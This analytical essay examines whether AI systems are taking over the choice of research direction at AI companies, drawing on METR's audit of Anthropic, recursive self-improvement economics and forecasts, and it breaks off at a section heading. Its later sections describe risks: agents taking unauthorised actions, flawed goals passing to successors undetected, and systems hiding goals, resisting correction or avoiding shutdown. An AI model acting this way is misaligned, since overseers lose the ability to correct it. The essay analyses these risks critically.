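Claude does best where the problem and the standard are both fixed. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. This doesn't require research taste, because timing the code is enough to tell which version is better. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was.

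The April 2026 safety project gave the agents more freedom. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study that situation in advance by putting a weak model in charge of a strong one.

The researchers measured success between two points. The lower point was how well the weak model did on its own, and the upper point was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score was

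(result − lower point) / (upper point − lower point)

If the weak model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the well-trained strong model gets 80 percent, for instance, a method that reaches 70 percent closes half the gap and scores 50 percent. Two human researchers scored 23 percent after about a week on the problem, and the agents scored 97 percent. In this example, those scores would mean getting 64.6 percent and 79.4 percent of the answers right.

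The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments, shared findings with one another and decided what to try next. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time. The result is good evidence that agents can do a large amount of competent research cheaply, but it doesn't show that they achieved more per hour than the people did.

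The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. This may be because agents that try many variations against a single score will find some that work only for the models and questions in that test. People do this too, but they can usually make fewer attempts. To discover the problem, someone had to look beyond the score and use the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

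The scoring rule also depended on having the correct answers. The problem is important because people may have to supervise a system that knows more than they do. In that situation nobody would have those answers, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap a method had closed. Agents can do well on the practice version because people found a way to make it checkable, and finding that version was a large part of the research.

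Agents have done less well on research that has no ready-made score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for a research question, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and researchers may judge an answer more harshly when it differs from their own. Still, these agents had to satisfy researchers rather than just raise a score, and the companies' figures mostly leave out tests of this kind.

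### Whether AI can learn which problems matter

None of these experiments required a model to choose the research problem. Anthropic suspects that AI systems may acquire research taste in time, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also allows that more data and computing power may not be enough to produce a great researcher's judgement, which might require a new kind of model.

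The comparison with jokes leaves out how long it takes to learn whether a judgement was right. Anybody can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense. In debugging, it becomes clear within hours or days whether a step was a detour, so every finished session gives a developer another example to train on. If a company decides to spend a year on one research problem, it may need the whole year to find out whether the decision was right, and it won't learn what the rejected problems would have produced. Csaszar found the same obstacle in business strategy, where firms also get few clear results to learn from.

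An AI company, however, can learn from more attempts than the accounting firm with its single launch. It can test hundreds of ideas on small models and drop the ones that fail before it pays for one large training run. The results would gradually show which kinds of problem had been worth studying. AI systems may therefore learn to choose directions in AI research before they learn to do so in business, if they learn to at all.

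Small experiments can be misleading. The safety project's result, for example, did not transfer cleanly to larger models. A company also makes its most important choices least often, which leaves few results to learn from. It might test 500 ideas on small models in a year but begin only two or three large training runs.

Anthropic argues that such choices may matter less than they seem to, because most progress in AI has come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas that changed the field, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, have arrived years apart. If this is right, AI could do most of the development work without choosing the direction, but that wouldn't mean AI was leading, because somebody would still have to decide what to scale up and which failures to fix. A company that prioritizes fixing false statements will build a different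 model from one that prioritizes fixing slow answers.

### The companies' interest in the figures

OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to publish impressive numbers about their own models. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, possibly the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Saying that a model "leads" a quarter of its research could make the company look more valuable to investors.

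The bias can also be towards lower numbers, because a company that reports very fast progress may invite regulation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

Staff surveys also have problems. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answer options. By October 2026, Anthropic's employees were estimating in informal Slack polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.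 Even a speedup that large would not show that the AI had chosen any part of the work.

METR's investigation, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside check so far. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including documents on research contributions that AI had made without human help, and interviewed about 15 staff. Their main question was whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, but staff also told them that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. They saw some signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes human researchers as remaining in control.

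In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Together with the 26 percent figure, this suggests that Claude leads many tasks but not yet the most important ones.

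METR's findings are more credible than Anthropic's own figures because METR is independent. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But outsiders can check only part of what it found. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version of a report of about 100 pages. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. METR's account of AI as mainly an assistant also depends partly on what Anthropic's employees told it, and people may not notice how much an assistant's suggestions shape their own ideas.

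### When there is too much to read

Researchers, like a board, can lose real authority when they have too much to review. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI's researchers may still be able to keep up. If reading and judging a day of an agent's work takes half an hour, each researcher would spend about an hour and a half a day on review. At 16 agent-workdays, review would fill the whole eight-hour day.

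Anthropic already describes problems of this sort. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company has added an automated reviewer to check new code for defects before it is merged. Employees who work with its models also come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. The obvious solution is to have an agent sort the ideas too.

Suppose agents propose 200 projects in a month, and another agent picks the best five for a meeting of senior researchers. The researchers carefully read and debate all five, then choose one. They have made a real choice, but AI has rejected 195 projects they never saw. If the sorting agent tends to pick projects whose results are easy to measure, the company will drift towards such projects, even though every decision at the meeting was sensible. Sako's objection about framing applies here too, because whoever draws up the list of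 options has already made much of the decision.

To find out who is choosing its projects, a company would have to keep a different kind of record from those published so far. For each project it pays for, the record would state who first proposed it, who wrote the test of success, which alternatives people saw, and what they changed before approving it. The company could also pick ten of the proposals the agent rejected at random and show them to the senior researchers, mixed in with the five the agent selected. If the researchers often chose one of the ten, the agent would be filtering out work they would have wanted to do.

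## Whether AI-led development could sustain itself

When AI speeds up AI research, its successor can be built sooner, and that successor may speed up the research again. This can happen whether people or AI systems choose the projects. If each round of development makes the next one faster, progress will keep accelerating. If the gains shrink from round to round, an AI company will still need more staff and chips to keep up its pace.

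### Good's argument

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Turing, made the case for acceleration in 1965. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems.
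2. A better system does that research better or faster.
3. Each improvement is large enough to bring about the next one even sooner, without extra people or computers.
4. Therefore, once AI systems can do the research, progress keeps accelerating.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong because the conclusion depends on a premise about the size of the gains. Even if a system did all of a company's research better than people do, each improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

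People, AI agents, automated graders and data centres can form the loop together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so the argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. This makes it hard to say when recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins. According to METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from a model to its successor, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for full autonomy. In the loosest sense, it is already happening. The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning that researchers and models were building the next models together.

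In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists avoid the term for this reason and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the amount of computing and every other outside input stay the same.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI-led development is sustaining itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that improvements can arrive faster even as each one takes more work. If an improvement takes 20 percent more work than the last but twice as many agents work on it, it will take 60 percent as long. Once the company stops adding agents, the next improvement will take longer.

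### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the premise about the size of the gains to a condition that data could test. In simplified notation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × c > 1

The letters stand for three links in the loop:

- *c* is how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient. Algorithms are twice as efficient if a company can train an equally good model with half the computing.
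- *u* is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. Making every researcher 10 percent more productive counts the same as hiring 10 percent more of them.
- *r* is the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They estimate from past data that *c* is about 6.5, so a 10 percent gain in efficiency adds roughly 0.65 points. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

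Suppose a company makes its algorithms 10 percent more efficient and its models gain 0.65 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort goes up by about 10 percent, which is enough to bring another 10 percent gain in efficiency. Development can therefore sustain itself only if each point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

The observed productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's researchers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. A 9 percent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies productivity by about four. At that rate, a 10 percent gain in efficiency brings only about 6 percent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not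 yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They also think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But the gain per point could have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the first 12 raised it by 6 percent and each of the last four by 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

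The threshold itself is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve run from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. Putting these into the formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives very different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Boost to research needed per point | Is 9 percent enough? |
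|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times, as in the paper | 15% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold still matters, because it multiplies whatever the company adds from outside. Write *k* for the product r × u × c. If *k* stays constant below 1, the size of training runs doesn't change, and the company's research staff and chips grow steadily, then the paper's equations imply that algorithms will eventually improve

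1 / (1 − k)

times as fast as they would without feedback. A *k* of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a *k* of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A company could therefore see a large and lasting speedup without ever reaching the point where progress accelerates by itself.

### The part of the work that stays slow

The feedback could also weaken if some part of the research can't go faster. Computer engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law. If people keep a share *h* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project goes

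1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose a project used to take 100 days. People keep the ten days of choosing experiments and judging results, and AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, in nine days. The project now takes 19 days, so it goes about 5.3 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the project will never take less than ten days.

| Share of the work people keep | AI ten times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
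|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If AI is 100 times faster than people and a company's people still do 10 percent of the work, making the AI even faster gains the company almost nothing, but giving the AI half of the people's remaining work nearly doubles the company's pace. Much of that remaining work is choosing the direction, so the company is more tempted to hand that choice to AI as AI gets faster at everything else.

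Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never becomes good at setting directions, because people would spend most of their time on the small fraction of work that requires this skill. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people would limit the total speedup, so the compounding would have to stop. If people kept 5 percent of the work, research could become at most 20 times faster until they handed over more.

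How much work people will keep is one of the things that experts disagree about. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

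| Picture | What happens to the work people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over even the hard tasks, because faster progress soon overcomes each obstacle | Progress accelerates and people understand less and less of it |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more tasks, but the research yields too little to drive further gains | Progress levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay with people | Progress continues at a manageable pace |
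| Expanding pie | Research keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because people on each side can explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, someone who expected slow progress could call it a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. Likewise, if AI automates most coding, that may be a step towards automating everything, or it may only show that coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

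Better tests would help, but at the time of the workshop the organisers knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction. They warned that evidence about these abilities might not appear until shortly before full automation. Meanwhile, a company could publish how much of its computing goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, which would show how far its managers trust the AI's judgement.

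### Does progress depend on taste?

Anthropic's suggestion that AI may acquire research taste in time has some support from outside the company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a study in which language models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

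Predicting which ideas will work is a useful part of taste, and researchers can check the predictions. But somebody else supplied the options, as in the Kickstarter tournament. The accepted paper is weaker evidence, because reviewers can like a paper that leads to no further progress. Models also lack skills other than taste. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

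Anthropic believes most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. If that's right, AI might drive progress even without taste. A footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues offers some support. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by a factor of about 700, without anyone replacing the transformer design GPT-2 already used. But people chose which improvements to try, so the figure doesn't show that the work needed no taste.

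In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will require new ideas. Past gains can't refute the need for new ideas, because a design can improve 700-fold and still have a limit.

Gains can also run out if AI is good at improving only part of the development process. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $4.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". While it lasted, it could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

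### Ideas or chips

An AI company could soon have far more researchers than it can supply with experiments. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of these experts, assuming the systems need about as much computing power to run as today's.

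Those AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If two million AI researchers shared enough chips for 10,000 experiments a week, each could run one experiment about every four years. They could plan each experiment carefully, but past a certain point extra researchers would add very little.

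The outcome depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea on a tiny model and predict how it will work in a large one, better algorithms will let them run many more experiments on the same chips. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues review suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. They think nobody yet knows which is true. Small tests can already predict some properties of large models, but not everything carries over, as Anthropic's safety project showed.

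Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, so a company whose models each depend on the last can train only about four a year. It can improve an existing model between runs, or shorten the runs by making training more efficient, but nobody has shown how much either would help.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers would help only when the computing also doubled, the supply of chips would be limiting progress. More capable models could still speed up progress by earning money to buy chips, but that loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres.

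### What happens after full automation

In a paper published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

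Their main calculation is about a later stage, when AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers then grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on the return to research, *r*. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the research effort eventually makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. That more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is 0.8, the same doubling of effort makes the software only 1.7 times as efficient, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

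Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

This is compatible with the finding that present feedback is too weak, since AI still does only part of the research. The weak point is the assumption that nothing else limits progress. A shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI systems doing research however quickly their number grew, and the estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was also growing fast.

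### Is progress speeding up?

AI progress seems to be accelerating by several measures. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster in early 2024. That was too early for AI research agents to be the main cause, because Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code a year later. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

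METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a larger estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised METR's researchers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

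A settled speedup of 1.7 would correspond to a *k* of about 0.4 in the formula for feedback below the threshold. This comparison is rough because METR looked at overall progress, while the formula covers only algorithms. Still, Anthropic could have reached this pace without feedback strong enough to sustain itself. If the pace is still rising, however, the feedback may be much stronger than one measurement suggests.

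OpenAI's use of computing power supports the same conclusion, though it is hard to interpret. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it probably finds the agents useful. But that share can't keep growing at this rate, and any progress that depended on the increase could slow down once it stopped.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than in tests, because real work is messier. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

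This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a 16-hour benchmark task as equal to 16 hours of ordinary research. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, since a company can save a lot of time by delegating many short tasks. People may also give better models harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. The two findings could both be right, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of similar quality, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone.

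### Better at research, but not at everything

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to continue. A system that gets better every week at making training code run faster would not necessarily get better at advising the accounting firm on whether to sell to freelancers.

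*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues against the assumption that automating AI research would soon lead to AI with superhuman ability in every field. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop had a similar doubt. They thought AI systems would need costly new data for each field, and that in many fields even the best experts learn by trial and error. Others found it obvious that a system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things.

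Both sides could be partly right, because AI research might produce models that learn from far fewer examples. Such a model could learn a new business from a few months of its records. But it would still have to wait for customers to respond, so if a launch takes a year to judge, the AI would have to wait that long too.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of automated AI research differ partly because they refer to different things. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what length of benchmark task corresponds to this point, or whether any length does.

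By November, the same group, the AI Futures Project, was emphasising a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi uses the same definition in *Quickly, There's No Time* but expects such an AI to take somewhat longer to arrive.

| Forecast or target | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
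| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI can do research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if some recent trends continue |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
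| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Less than 50% chance in 2027 |

None of these definitions requires AI to choose the direction of a real company's research. Clark's is about what a system could do, and a company might not let it. The definition of an Automated Coder compares losing a company's human engineers with losing its AI coders. A company could prefer to lose its engineers because AI writes nearly all its code, and still suffer badly without them. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares AI alone with people alone, but a real company can have both, and its people might still improve on the AI's choice of projects.

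The forecasts also change quickly. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027, largely because of METR's estimate for a single company. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but if one new measurement can shift the date by a year, the date is very uncertain.

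Forecasters were more cautious in a METR pilot study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimated the chance that effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 8 percent. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 was available.

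### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways the next few years could go. In one, the trend stalls. Models may stop gaining much from more data and computing, or the world may not be able to build chips and power stations fast enough. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes as companies learn to use the AI that already exists.

One reason to think a stall is unlikely is that every ability measured so far has kept improving along the same curve. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a curve that will level off can look exponential until shortly before it does. Toner and colleagues similarly argue that if no obstacle to automation has appeared yet, there may be none, or AI may not have reached it.

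Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people still set the research directions and 100 of them can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Amdahl's law suggests that those people could keep no more than 1 percent of the original work if development were to run 100 times faster, and no more than 0.1 percent if it were to run 1,000 times faster. On the project that used to take 100 days, the ten days people spent choosing experiments and judging results would shrink to less than one day at 100 times the speed, and to less than an hour of an eight-hour day at 1,000 times. They could still decide the general direction in that time, but they would have to accept most of the AI's other choices without reading them.

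The remaining future Anthropic describes is full recursive self-improvement. The pace would depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI systems find better ways to use it, while people would mostly oversee and check the work. The step from the middle future to this one might be hard to notice, because a company that works 1,000 times faster and leaves its people less than an hour per project has already given up most of the choices that distinguish the two.

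## Dangers when AI chooses the direction, and ways to keep the choice with people

An AI developer could hand over direction completely. Its system would decide what to build, how to release and sell it, and how to train the system's own successor, while the directors approved plans they had no time to read. The company might do well for years and still cause serious harm if the system pursued goals that nobody intended, or if the people who control it used it to gain power over everyone else. The company could also be one of many that each give up a little more control, until people no longer direct the economy.

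### Mistakes that pass from one model to the next

The argument about unintended goals runs like this:

1. Developers can't yet make sure that training gives a system exactly the goals they intended.
2. A system that leads development chooses what its successor learns from and which tests it has to pass.
3. Flaws in the system's goals can therefore enter its successor, and the system's tests may miss them.
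4. More capable successors will pursue those goals more effectively.
5. Therefore the developer could end up with a system that works against people's interests and that nobody can correct.

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and OpenAI shelved a model partly for this reason. These incidents support the premise about training, but they are weak evidence that flaws pass from one model to the next, because people still set the direction of research at these companies.

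Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It added that models might instead find better ways to make their successors safe, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. The outcome depends on whether each generation removes more flaws than it adds. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and each successor misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the last, the tenth successor will misbehave in about one task in 17. If each successor misbehaves only two-thirds as often as the last, the tenth will misbehave in about one task in 58,000.

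The developer may not know which of these is happening, because it can count only the misbehaviour its tests detect. For example, a model might misbehave ten times in 10,000 tasks, with tests that catch eight of those cases. If its successor misbehaved 20 times in the same number of tasks and the new tests caught only six, the company would record an improvement even though misbehaviour had doubled.

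Much of this argument holds even if, as some people object, an AI system has no aims of its own. A system that picks training data by its effect on test scores will build a successor that is good at passing tests, whether or not it wants anything. The objection is stronger against a worse version of the danger, in which a system hides its goals and resists correction to protect them. A system without aims would have nothing to protect, and people could fix a flaw once they noticed it. However, a system strongly trained to finish its tasks may avoid a shutdown because it would leave a task unfinished, and to anyone trying to correct the system, this would look much like having an aim.

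AI can also improve oversight. Anthropic calculated that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs. This is a real gain, but the review would still have missed most of the bugs, and they were ordinary ones. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the code's author may also share its blind spots, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did. Developers could reduce that risk by using another company's model for the review.

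### Power without other people's help

A system that does exactly what its controllers want would avoid the problem of unintended goals, but it would make a different danger worse:

1. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or abuse power has needed many other people to do the work.
2. Those people can refuse, strike or warn the public.
3. Capable AI systems could do much of this work, and would obey whoever controls them.
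4. Only a few people control the most capable systems.
5. Therefore a few people could gain power that nobody else can check.

The need for cooperation protects people from illegal plans even when most participants are loyal. If each participant has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others, a plan that needs 200 people has less than a 2 percent chance of staying secret, compared with about 82 percent for a plan that needs ten.

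AI companies are subject to the same kind of check. In July 2026 their employees began signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that calls for the means to slow automated AI research and has 1,171 signatories. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. The companies have to take these concerns seriously because they would struggle to replace so many researchers. If AI systems did the research, these employees' resignations would not slow it much.

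However, the people who run an AI company don't control everything they need. Owners can dismiss managers, courts can enforce the law, and the company depends on outsiders for chips, electricity and customers. Several companies also have models of similar ability, so none can easily dictate to the rest. These are good reasons to doubt that a handful of managers could seize power soon. The reasons would be weaker if automated research gave one company a growing lead, which depends on how strong the feedback between models becomes. They also don't apply if the people seizing power are the owners or a government. Anthropic mentions authoritarian surveillance of whole populations as one possible use of AI that multiplies what a small organisation can do.

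### Giving up control a little at a time

People could lose control even if no AI system misbehaves and nobody tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six claims, which can be put as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work.
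3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for example when companies use their profits to influence the law.
6. People could therefore become permanently unable to steer their own future, or even to meet their basic needs.

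Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they also do useful work. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI did the work, by default most income would no longer go to workers, and their preferences would have less effect on what companies produce.

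Competition makes the process hard to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that let AI decide. Even a small difference in yearly growth would add up. If a careful firm grows by 5 percent a year and a rival that delegates more grows by 8 percent, the rival's size relative to the careful firm will double in about 25 years. The rival's managers could hand over control gradually, without ever making one large decision to do so.

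One objection is that owners would still hold the money and the legal rights. Even if wages disappeared, shareholders would receive the profits, and governments could tax those profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer this way while losing influence over economic decisions, which they call "relative disempowerment". An owner who can't follow what a company does has formal authority to change its direction but little real authority. People who own no shares would depend entirely on governments, which would no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

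How governments would treat people they don't need is uncertain. Many states that rely on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than states that depend on taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Today's democracies would also have courts, elections and welfare systems in place when they entered an AI economy. People are therefore less likely to lose their political rights than the argument implies, though Norway still needed its citizens' work.

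A firm whose AI system chooses bad products will lose customers, so firms have a reason to delegate only to systems that choose well. This protects people from incompetent systems, but it doesn't keep the choice with people, because customers don't usually know or care who chose a product and won't leave a firm because its managers have nothing left to decide. A strategy can also do harm while succeeding for the firm, as it did for the owners of the pricing agents that kept prices high.

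*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI improves without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

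### What the proposed measures would protect

Companies, their employees and governments have responded with policies and proposals that would keep different decisions with people:

| Measure | What people would decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research thresholds in safety policies | Whether to keep developing a model that can automate AI research | Companies write their own; a California law makes the largest developers publish and follow a framework |
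| A verifiable option to pause | Whether all leading developers stop | Proposal |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | How fast automated AI research advances | Request to the US government |
| Evaluators inside companies | Nothing directly, but outsiders can see who is deciding | Voluntary, and under way at Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed laws | Whether a company may train or release a model, or use it to build the next | Proposal; Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |
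| White House accord | Whether a company's safety controls are good enough | In effect but voluntary |

These measures limit how fast or how far an AI company may go, but none of them requires a person to choose its research projects. Within those limits, the company could still let its AI system set the direction.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

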